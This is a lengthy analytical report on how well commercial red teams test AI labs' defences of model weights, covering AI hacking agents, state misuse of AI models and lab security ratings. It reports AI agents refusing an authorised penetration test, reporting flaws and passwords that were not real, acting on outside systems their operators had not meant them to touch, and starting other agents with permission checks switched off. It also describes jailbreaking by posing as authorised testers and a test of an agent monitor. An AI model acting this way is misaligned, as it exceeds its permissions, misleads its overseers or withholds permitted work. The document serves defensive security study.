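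A small trial can still pick the wrong team. Suppose one team has an 80 percent chance of finding each weakness and another has a 60 percent chance. The weaker team has about a 22 percent chance of doing at least as well as the stronger one in a trial with ten weaknesses, and about a 3 percent chance in a trial with 40. These figures assume that finding one weakness does not help a team find the next, so the lab should spread the weaknesses across separate parts of the network.

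The lab can choose weaknesses that test what the exams leave out, such as a new flaw in its own cluster software that no public exploit would work on. It should also use different weaknesses for each bidder, because testers move from firm to firm and may take their notes with them.

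## Experiments with AI that finds and exploits vulnerabilities

A lab that holds such a trial can now include AI agents among the competitors. These are AI models that use software tools to work through long tasks, and they can find weaknesses, write exploits and move through a network with little human help. They are improving so fast that most results from 2025 are out of date, but an experiment from that year still offers a useful direct comparison between agents and professional testers.

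### Agents against professionals on a university network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) paid ten security professionals $2,000 each to look for weaknesses in a large university's computer science networks. The networks had about 8,000 machines, mostly running Unix-type systems, and each tester received an account with a student's privileges. Six existing AI agents and two versions of ARTEMIS, an agent the researchers had built, attempted the same task. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model gives jobs to other models, which work in parallel, and a separate module checks their findings.

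The researchers compared ARTEMIS's first ten hours of work with about ten hours of work by each professional. They scored each flaw by how hard it was to find and exploit and how much damage it could do. The better version of ARTEMIS came second, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It reported 11 flaws, nine of them real, while the winner reported 13, all real. A cheaper version beat half of the professionals, but nearly half of its reports were false alarms. Three of the six other agents found nothing, two of them because they refused the task.

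In 2025, the cheaper version of the agent cost $18 an hour to run, while the better one cost $59, about the average hourly pay of an American tester.

ARTEMIS and the professionals missed different flaws. Eight of the ten professionals took over a Windows machine through a remote-control page that ARTEMIS, which worked only with text, could not operate properly. ARTEMIS got into an old server that the professionals had given up on when their browsers refused to load its login page. When the researchers gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed, it found all four, so it apparently had more trouble noticing them than exploiting them.

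The ten professionals found 49 different flaws between them, and none found more than 13. A lab that hires one good tester for a short test can therefore expect that person to miss most of the flaws. An AI agent that searches differently is worth adding even if it is no better than the tester.

The experiment did not measure stealth, because the university's IT staff knew about the test and let through suspicious activity they would normally have blocked. Ten hours is also much shorter than an ordinary penetration test, let alone a 12-week red-team exercise.

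### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has measured progress since then. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each of a set of hacking tasks, then finds the longest tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the American lab Anthropic released in September 2025, that length was 16 minutes, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Anthropic's next major hacking model, Claude Mythos Preview, then completed all six of the tasks that take an expert more than eight hours on every attempt, so the set was too easy to measure the model's limit.

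AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. One range, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps to complete. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. No model had finished Cooling Tower before. Both ranges gave the attacker initial access, had no defenders and contained an attack route that the designers had planted.

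AISI designed a harder range, Zero Energy, with advice from the NCSC. It imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Experts reviewed its security, and nobody planted a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that OpenAI's two Astra models broke in without human help every time they completed a run, while the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

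| Model | Successful runs | Median computing cost of a success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 |

The figures come from Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), which also reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Sol might have succeeded with more time or better instructions. AISI was struck that the Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, behaviour it had not seen in its ranges before.

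Each attempt costs $168 in computing, so about 1,000 attempts would cost as much as a DORA test at the low end of the typical price range. This excludes the cost of the people who would set up the attack, check the findings and explain them to the client.

The Zero Energy range had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders, so the result does not show whether the models could stay hidden. The network had no cloud systems and no real users to deceive. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, though no passwords. The exercise was therefore closest to an assumed-breach test. The next version of the range will test entry from outside separately. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so an ordinary customer would not get the same help.

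### New flaws in real software

Researchers can test how well a model attacks on a simulated network, but they need real products to learn whether it finds zero-days that matter. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

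Anthropic said its search of OpenBSD cost under $20,000 for about 1,000 runs and found a 27-year-old flaw along with several dozen other faults. By Ablon and Bogart's figures, $20,000 would pay for little more than a month of one developer's time. But the 27-year-old flaw let an attacker crash a machine, not take it over, and stealing model weights requires flaws that give access.

Mythos Preview was also much better than earlier models at building exploits. In an Anthropic experiment with known flaws in the Firefox browser, it produced 181 working exploits, compared with two from the previous model. Anthropic had removed some of the browser's normal protections, so most of those exploits would not have been enough to take over a user's computer.

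Anthropic began a programme worth more than $100 million to help secure important software, and some sceptics accused it of exaggerating the danger. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), they pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks. That comparison is a better argument against Mythos Preview being unique than against AI being good at this work. Newer models have since shown that AI is good at it. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of exploit building, and found exploitable zero-days in browsers and operating systems on its own, according to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

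The security company Irregular has tested models on real software and hardware with no planted vulnerabilities. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular reports that the model found and exploited several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, including some in widely used software and mobile systems. GPT-6 Astra still failed most of the challenges that Irregular rates medium or hard, and all of the elite ones. A red team with GPT-6 Astra could expect to find flaws that few commercial teams could have found in 2024, but it could not count on finding one in the particular product protecting a lab's weights.

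### Agents that play state groups

A red team might also ask an AI agent that can attack networks to imitate a particular state unit. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 public descriptions of five groups: Russia's Unit 26165, Unit 74455 and Cozy Bear; the Chinese group APT41; and North Korea's Lazarus Group. Each version attacked two simulated networks, one modelled on a technology company and the other on a pair of organisations with military-style protection. Another AI agent had half an hour to prepare before defending the network. The researchers ran each combination of group and network twice, with a different defending model each time, for a total of 20 experiments.

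All ten attacks on the company succeeded, and the agents took over between 2 and 12 of its roughly 20 machines. All ten attacks on the better-divided network failed or ended in a draw. In one of these, the attacker took over two machines after the defender's session had ended. Who won depended on the layout of the network and on whether the defender replaced preset passwords on its own security tools. It did not depend on which group the attacker imitated or how strong the defending model was.

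That result is encouraging for labs that separate their networks, but the attackers had only about five and a half hours. In earlier work on the same two networks, an AI attacker with no opponent needed about four hours to take over the company network completely and about 48 hours to do the same to the divided network. Separation may therefore have mainly delayed the attackers, and a state unit can continue an attack for much longer than 48 hours.

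The attacks were less impressive as imitations of the real groups. On the company network, 55 to 80 percent of the techniques each agent used appear in the public profile of the group it was playing, but many groups share those techniques, and each agent used only a minority of the techniques in its group's profile. All five agents began in the same way. None wrote custom malware, hid its communications or removed forensic evidence, although several of the real groups are known for their stealth. The defender noticed nothing in three of the ten successful attacks, mainly because the attacker had taken over a trusted management tool.

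Balassone and colleagues conclude that individuals can now operate like state groups, which would make it much harder to identify attackers by their methods. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, the company that develops the agents. Their experiments support only the narrower conclusion that an agent can cheaply reproduce the ordinary part of a state group's work, which good commercial teams could already do. The agent did not reproduce the group's patience and concealment, which are harder to copy.

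### State hackers use AI too

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had succeeded against a few. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and people stepped in for a handful of decisions. It sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work, much as ARTEMIS reported flaws that did not exist. The operators had told Claude that they worked for a security company carrying out authorised tests.

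Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes how this way of working has spread. One Russian-speaking group, which Anthropic links to the SVR's Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its agents monitored whether security products recognised its malware, and rewrote any that was recognised until the products no longer detected it. People's main role was to choose the targets and adjust the agents' instructions.

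Criminals achieved similar results. A suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a group known for theft and extortion, broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all the work. Anthropic concludes that AI "has collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state operations and individuals.

The cases are good evidence for that claim, but a state has more than labour and tools. The Russian group also broke into at least three suppliers of hotel Wi-Fi to reach guests connected with Ukraine, which a commercial red team would not have been allowed to do. Anthropic also did not show that lone attackers can now defeat the best-defended targets. Its report covers selected cases that it detected among users of its own models, so a state that runs a model on its own computers would not appear in it. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its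 most capable models, Fable and Mythos.

Similar evidence comes from outside the labs. According to Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), suspected Chinese state hackers had reportedly used autonomous agents against several government bodies in one Asian country by mid-August, although Booz Allen is a defence contractor that argues for more spending on such tools. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that the NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC says none of the weaknesses exploited in these attacks are new. Many of the attackers use software developed for red teams, so at this level testers and attackers already have the same tools.

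### What happens to old stockpiles

If AI makes software flaws easy to find, it could erode a state's advantage in zero-days. Testers could find flaws of their own, and software makers could find and fix the ones the state has been saving.

There are signs that developers are fixing flaws faster. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC's chief executive said in November that the Linux kernel project had patched more than 1,000 flaws in a single month. The article also reports that large software makers were fixing hundreds in one update. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows how many of those flaws a state held, and many were probably useless to an intruder.

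By Ablon and Bogart's figures, which predate these models, a state that started with 50 zero-days and found no more would have about 32 left after three years. If AI tripled the yearly risk of exposure, it would have about 14. To keep its stock at 50 despite the higher risk, the state would need to find about 22 new flaws a year instead of seven. At $100,000 each, those 22 would cost $2.2 million a year, a trivial sum for a large agency.

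How AI affects the gap between red teams and states depends on how many flaws are left to find. If AI finds most of the serious flaws in a product and its maker fixes them, the remaining ones will be rare and expensive to find, and states will be better able to afford the search. If the supply of flaws is almost endless, states will always have zero-days, but red teams could have some too, so the gap would narrow without the lab becoming any safer. So far, the record numbers of fixes are consistent with both possibilities, because a large backlog would look much the same as an endless supply.

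A published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, and capable models help them turn that information into an exploit faster.

### More attempts and fewer rules

States can use the same models more heavily than testers can. In AISI's tests, models performed better as they were allowed more tokens, up to 100 million, and AISI thinks they would have kept improving beyond that. Suppose, using invented odds, that each run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a usable flaw in a lab's remote-access gateway and costs $168. A red team that spends $10,000 can afford about 60 runs and has a 6 percent chance of finding a flaw. A state that spends $840,000 gets 5,000 runs and a 99 percent chance, for less than a tenth of the budget RAND assigns to an OC4 operation.

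A tester's duty to report each flaw matters less if finding the next one costs a few thousand dollars instead of taking two months' work. As discovery gets cheaper, the advantage shifts from hoarding flaws to having money to search for them.

Attackers may also find AI easier to adopt. An NCSC official argues in Martin (2026), *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, that defenders cannot yet use it as freely as attackers can. An attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes someone else's server, but a defender whose agent crashes a server has caused the kind of outage the agent was meant to prevent. Hired testers face the same risk as defenders because they work on clients' live systems.

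### Who gets the strongest models

AI companies partly determine whether testers or state units have the better model by restricting who can use it. OpenAI rates both of its GPT-6.2 models as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in its safety framework. It gives the version that refuses fewer hacking requests only to approved security users, through a programme called Daybreak, and monitors how they use it. The ordinary versions are much stricter. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests that try to trick a model into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic first offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, mainly large technology and security companies and maintainers of important software.

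A small testing firm without approval may have to work with a model that refuses its requests, as two agents in the ARTEMIS experiment did. It could instead use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the maker's supervision. AISI found that open-weight models trailed the best closed models on hacking tasks by four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The analysis only covered progress up to February 2026, and AISI warns that open models may not repeat the jumps that followed. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

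If the length of task that models can manage doubles every 4.7 months, a model six to seven months behind can manage tasks about 36 to 41 percent as long. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never succeeded on Zero Energy, while its successor succeeded every time.

Access to restricted models could give an approved commercial team a better tool than some of the state units it imitates have, which has rarely been the case. A Chinese or Russian unit without access may have to use open models, or get round the restrictions with false identities, stolen accounts or illegal resellers. The commercial team's advantage would last only months, and the team would have no such advantage over American agencies or any state that had secretly built or stolen a stronger model. A state that stole a leading lab's weights could remove the safeguards and use the model for its next break-in.

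AI labs are unusual clients because they can lend testers a model that nobody outside the lab has. A lab should ask a red team which models it may use, with which safeguards, and whether it would do better with the lab's own model. If the lab lends its model, it has to control an agent that is good at breaking into networks while that agent runs inside the network that holds the lab's weights.

### Which parts of capability AI changes

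Of the differences between commercial red teams and state hacking units, AI changes skill the most. A mediocre team with a strong model can now do technical work that used to require specialists, including on Linux, where many testing firms are weak. Teams still need experienced people to choose goals, recognise false alarms and judge which actions might expose the team. A former state operator's knowledge of particular exploits is probably worth less than it was, and experience of hiding from alert defenders is worth relatively more, since none of these experiments shows that AI agents can hide reliably.

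Hacking tools are also becoming cheaper to develop. Agents can write an implant for a single client and rewrite it when a security product detects it, as the Russian group's agents did. A state's large collection of reliable exploits remains harder to match.

AI also lets testers afford to spend longer watching for a lab's next mistake. One run a day at $168 would cost about $61,000 a year in computing, less than half the low end of the typical price range for a DORA test, and could catch an opening that lasts only a day. AISI staff spent two weeks using several models to search a copy of AISI's research platform for configuration errors, and found and fixed several real ones. A state unit could still watch for longer, and could have started years ago.

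AI has the least effect on access. A model can write a more convincing deceptive email, but it cannot tap a cable, tamper with a delivery or recruit an engineer. States can use AI to get more from the access they already have, for example by reading stolen mailboxes that their analysts never had time for. This could help a large agency such as the NSA more than it helps any red team.

Permission may even become harder to get. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that several models under test that year acted on outside systems their operators had not meant them to touch. A cloud provider that already limits human testers has reason to be stricter with an agent that can try thousands of things an hour. A lab can reduce the danger by blocking the agent's internet access, monitoring it live and giving it an isolated copy of the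 network to attack.

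## Assessments of AI labs and what a test can show

No leading AI lab appears to have published the full results of a red-team attack on its model weights, so outsiders have to judge the labs' security from press reports and the labs' own writing.

### The December 2026 ratings

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop major criminal groups. It cited two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to the Reuters story *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches* in The Jerusalem Post. Brianna Rosen, who used to work on the White House National Security Council and has examined the two labs' defences, told the newspaper on the record that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3".

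Anthropic disputed how the report characterised the assessments and said that RAND had made them without access to the company's internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). The objection is reasonable, because an outsider cannot see many of the protections that SL3 requires, such as independent layers of defence around the weights. But without that access, RAND could have erred in either direction, by overlooking protections that exist or by giving credit for some that work badly in practice.

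None of these accounts mentions an attempted break-in. The ratings therefore resemble an audit more than a red-team exercise, and a lab with every protection on the SL3 list could still have set one up wrongly.

Rosen thinks better security would require the labs to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and give fewer employees access to sensitive information. Mehta (2026) says in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that these measures could slow research. Rosen also wants the government to share classified threat assessments with the labs, which would help red teams choose realistic scenarios. Anne Neuberger, who once led intelligence operations at the NSA, thinks the labs should have to do much more.

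### What Anthropic puts out of scope

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report supports the newspaper's main point. It says that the company's protections for model weights are meant to stop criminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. Sophisticated insiders and state attackers with new chains of zero-days are out of scope, according to a security blog's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic adds that no frontier developer, including itself, can yet stop such attackers.

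On 14 May 2025, Anthropic widened the exclusion for insiders. Its policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, according to the company's list of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). Eight days later, the company used these protections, which it calls ASL-3, for the first time, activating them for a new model, Claude Opus 4.

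The policy at that time did cover state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It therefore included a state unit that tried common passwords at thousands of companies, but not one that developed a new attack specifically for Anthropic. Many real attacks fall between these two cases. Midnight Blizzard chose Microsoft deliberately but got in by guessing a password, so it is unclear whether the policy would have covered a similar attack on Anthropic.

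The August report lists ten controls that protect the weights. For example, two people must approve access to the weights, and users of privileged cloud accounts must reauthenticate every hour, which limits how long a thief can use a stolen login. Anthropic redacted its caveats about six of the ten controls and did not say which six. Publishing the caveats would help attackers, but without them outsiders can't tell which controls are weak. A red team under a confidentiality agreement could read the full text and start by testing those six.

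Anthropic expects its model weights to become harder to protect. It is adding computing from providers whose security varies, and AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than defences. Stealing the weights also becomes more attractive as the company makes it harder to misuse its models or copy them through distillation.

Anthropic recommends a higher security standard for the whole industry than it has reached itself. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy names SL4 and calls for protection against insiders, including the chief executive.

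### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the testers they name

In March 2025 OpenAI announced that it had hired SpecterOps, a commercial red team, to carry out simulated attacks on its corporate, cloud and production systems. The firm is best known for BloodHound, a program that maps how an intruder could get from an ordinary account to an administrator's in a Windows network. OpenAI did not publish the results. Its safety framework of April 2025 also calls for regular outside audits of its security.

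In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind tied its security goals to RAND's levels. It recommended SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. These are targets, so they do not show what level DeepMind's systems have reached. Google also owns Mandiant, which sells red-team exercises, and has its own red team.

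In October 2024 Anthropic planned to work with "a diverse range" of outside red teams and penetration testers, who would simulate insider attacks and tampering with software from suppliers. It did not name them. Anthropic described one outside test in its August 2026 report. An employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's AI agents and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. The test covered the detection of misbehaving AI, so it provides little evidence about whether a foreign service could steal the weights.

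Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets rules for choosing outside reviewers of its risk reports and deciding what they can see. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) writes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have asked for a review of the August report but had not. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called on 4 December for independent evaluators to have access to AI developers' internal systems. Such access would answer the company's own complaint about RAND, but evaluators could read documents and interview staff without trying to break in.

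None of these statements claims that a test has shown a lab can withstand a capable state.

### What a failed break-in is worth

If a red team reaches the weights by a route that a real attacker could use, the lab has a weakness, whoever the testers are. A failed attempt is stronger evidence of good security if the same testers would usually have broken into a weak lab.

In an example with invented numbers, 100 of 1,000 labs are strong enough to resist a state unit, and the other 900 are weak. Any tester has a 5 percent chance of breaking into a strong lab, through luck or a temporary mistake by the lab. A commercial team has a 60 percent chance of breaking into a weak lab, and a team as good as a state unit has a 95 percent chance.

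The commercial team fails against 95 of the strong labs and 360 of the weak ones, so about 21 percent of the 455 labs that pass its test are strong. The state-grade team also fails against 95 strong labs but only 45 weak ones, so about 68 percent of the labs that pass its test are strong. The table also includes a commercial team that receives enough help from the lab to raise its success rate against weak labs to 80 percent.

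| Tester | Chance of breaking into a weak lab | Chance the lab is strong if the test fails to break in | Chance the lab is strong if the test succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial team | 60% | 21% | 0.9% |
| Commercial team with help | 80% | 35% | 0.7% |
| State-grade team | 95% | 68% | 0.6% |

A successful break-in is almost equally bad news from all three teams. A failed one is much better news from the state-grade team.

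The starting figure of 10 percent may be too high. On the same day as the Financial Times report, The New York Times reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of breaching sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI, according to The Jerusalem Post. Reuters could not verify that report either. If even intelligence agencies struggle to keep such attackers out, few labs are likely to manage it. With a starting chance of 1 percent, a commercial team's failure to break in raises the figure to only about 2 percent, and a state-grade team's failure raises it to about 16 percent.

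If a lab hired three commercial teams and their results were independent, three failed break-ins would raise the chance that the lab is strong from 10 percent to about 60 percent. But commercial teams lack many of the same tools and kinds of access, so they are likely to miss the same weaknesses. Suppose that 300 of the 900 weak labs have only weaknesses that need a state's access or tools, and that commercial teams break into those labs as rarely as into strong ones. To succeed against 60 percent of all weak labs, a commercial team must then break into 87.5 percent of the other 600. Two failed break-ins would raise the chance that a lab is strong to only about 24 percent, and further failures could never raise it above 25 percent, because commercial teams cannot tell the 100 strong labs from those 300 weak ones.

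Changing the kind of test can therefore be more useful than repeating it.

### Making up for what testers lack

A lab can supply some of what a commercial team lacks:

| Test design | What it supplies | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed breach | Access to a first account or machine | Whether an attacker could get that access, and who would notice |
| Pretended zero-day | Tools | Whether the flaw exists, and the traces a real exploit would leave |
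| Full access to design and code | Time spent studying the target, and some skill | Differences between the documents and the live system |
| Longer engagement | Time | Routes through people and suppliers that have not agreed |
| Granted interception point | Access to network traffic | Phone companies, private devices and tampered hardware |
| Check on how fast data can leave | Little, because the result depends less on the testers | Tampering with the equipment that enforces the limit, and physical theft |

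An assumed breach puts an upper limit on part of the risk. If testers reach the weights from an engineer's laptop in 30 percent of attempts, an attacker's overall chance by that route is 30 percent multiplied by the chance of taking over such a laptop. The lab may not know the second number, but the overall chance can't be more than 30 percent. This limit holds only if a state's operators would do no better than the testers after entry. The lab should also vary the starting point, since it may learn more from a test that begins at a network appliance without security software, or at a supplier's maintenance account, than from one that begins at another laptop.

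To simulate zero-days, the lab can give the testers a fixed number of passes. With each pass, the testers choose one product and receive the control that a successful exploit would give them. RAND's benchmark for SL4 requires four independent security layers, so a team with three passes, each enough to defeat one layer, should still not reach the weights. If it does, the lab has fewer independent layers than it thought.

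Giving testers designs and source code saves them the months that a state unit might spend learning how a network works, but documents can also mislead them. Anthropic's August report describes an incident in which old instructions led an AI agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, on computers with very sensitive resources. Staff found out when one of those agents deleted a large number of jobs. Testers who had read only the official design would have had little reason to look for this, so testers should also be able to examine the live settings.

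A lab may want to hide the location of decoy files even from a well-informed team. Anthropic planned in 2024 to set up fake model weights that raise an alarm when an intruder touches them. If the testers know which files are fake, they will avoid them, and the lab will not learn whether the decoys work. The lab could keep the decoys' location secret in a first test and reveal it in a second, since a state with an agent on the staff might know it.

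A large lab can afford a longer engagement. A full year would cost roughly €650,000 to €2.2 million at the rate of a typical 12-week DORA test. The testers could then attack new data centres as they open, which matters if security at new sites is as uneven as Anthropic expects. But even a long test does not reveal whether a state unit got in two years ago and is still there. The lab needs other specialists to search for intruders while the red team works.

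An interception point lets testers read or change traffic as if they controlled a cable. Until recently, a lab could be fairly satisfied if the testers found only encrypted data. On 2 December 2026 the NSA warned that unpublished discoveries by AI companies pose a "significant threat" to encryption, though it and other US officials said the risk was not immediate and widespread. According to Faisal, the agency also says adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read later.

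A lab can test for this by giving the red team a recording of one encrypted connection between data centres, along with the keys, as if a state had broken the encryption. If the lab encrypts the weights again before sending them, with a separate key that never travels over the connection, the testers should still find nothing useful. If they can read the weights, the lab knows which transfers to protect first. It cannot protect copies that a state has already recorded, although old weights lose some of their value as better models appear.

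These designs do not reproduce a spy who befriends a researcher over several years, or give the lab permission to attack its suppliers. A team that reaches the weights with three passes and an engineer's laptop has shown that the remaining defences fail, but not how likely a state is to obtain that access.

Nobody has measured how much such help raises a commercial team's success rate, so the 80 percent in the example is a guess. A lab could get some idea of the effect by having the team first work without help, then adding one kind of help at a time and recording how far the team gets after each.

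### Checking how fast the weights could leave

Limits on outgoing data are attractive because they can slow even an intruder who has got past the other defences. In 2025, Anthropic described its own limits as "preliminary".

To check such a limit, testers can put a dummy file the size of the weights inside the protected area and try to send it out. They should try every connection, including backups, software logs and the channel that carries the model's answers to customers. Engineers can time each attempt and record when an alarm goes off.

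The model's answers are a difficult case because the lab cannot block them without shutting down its product. A service that sent out a million four-byte tokens a second would send four megabytes a second, or a terabyte in about three days. A thief who could hide stolen data in 1 percent of this traffic would need about 290 days to take a one-terabyte file, or 29 days to take a tenth of it. The lab would therefore have to check that the answers came from the model, as well as limit their volume.

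The lab also has to copy the weights quickly when it opens a new data centre. An attacker who can add a server to the list of approved destinations may be able to copy them at the same speed, so testers should try to do this. They should also total the outbound data limits across all the lab's sites. If ten sites hold the weights and each allows a tenth of the file to leave before an alarm, an intruder with access to all ten could take the whole file without setting off any alarms.

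Testers have to measure the live connections, because the settings may be wrong. According to thezvi, Anthropic's models had unintended internet access on 141,006 occasions during an evaluation, and the company noticed only in a large review after events at OpenAI. That was a test environment, and the weights may be much better protected, but it is a reason not to accept a network diagram as proof that a system is isolated.

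### Labs that fail against lesser attackers

One could reply that the gap between commercial teams and states hardly matters yet, because labs still fail against much weaker opponents. In September 2026 three researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026) notes that they were taking part in a bug-hunting programme. Their success proves that OpenAI had a weakness, but not necessarily one that could lead an attacker to the model weights.

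Anthropic has also had security failures. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for it used a flaw in a data-collection platform to get a key to its models. The key gave them access for about two weeks to Mythos Preview, which was then available only to selected organisations. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and the contractors did not get the model's weights. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic also admitted errors in its security processes and wrote that this standard of rigour would be "insufficient for more capable future models".

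Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, needed even less to steal confidential files about the company's AI chips and software. A US jury convicted him of the theft in January 2026. He had copied the material into a notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. A red team with one cooperative employee could have tried the same method.

These cases strongly support hiring a commercial team now. A lab at or below SL3 probably has many weaknesses that such a team can find. Fixing them also hinders state units, which use stolen passwords and known flaws whenever they can.

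The reply is weaker as a reason to postpone defending against states. Some of the necessary measures, such as secure buildings and specially designed chips, take years to prepare. A lab that starts on them only after it has stopped every criminal will remain exposed to states for those years.

Commercial tests also become less informative as a lab improves. Once labs have fixed their easy weaknesses, those that are still weak mostly have flaws that commercial teams cannot exploit. If a team's success rate against weak labs falls from 60 to 20 percent, its failure to break in raises the original 10 percent chance that the lab could withstand a state to only about 12 percent. A lab that has just finished two years of repairs may be especially proud of passing such a test, although the result is almost no evidence that it could withstand a state.

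### When a passed test misleads

This is why some people may worry that commercial tests do harm. In the original example, a lab that took a passed test as proof that it could resist a state would be wrong 79 percent of the time. It might then put a more dangerous model on the same systems, or delay isolating its network because the spending no longer seemed urgent. Investors and governments could make the same mistake if they saw only a one-page summary.

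But a lab that skips the test keeps all the weaknesses the team would have found. The harm comes from how people read the result, which the lab can influence. Before the test, it can write down which attackers the exercise imitates and what it would conclude if the testers failed. The final report can then state how long the testers had, which systems they could not attack, how many passes they used and where they started. A board that reads "the team failed in 12 weeks, without a zero-day and without touching any supplier" is less likely to think the lab is safe from Russia's SVR.

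Anthropic's risk report states plainly that some state attackers are out of scope. A customer told only that outside experts had tested the company's security would probably assume broader protection.

A trial with planted weaknesses can also show how much confidence a pass justifies, if some of the weaknesses are of the kind a state would use, such as a tampered update from a supplier. If the team finds nearly all of them, its failure to break into the live system is fairly reassuring about weaknesses of those kinds. But if it finds the weak passwords and misses the tampered update, the lab knows that the test has barely examined its defences against tampered updates.
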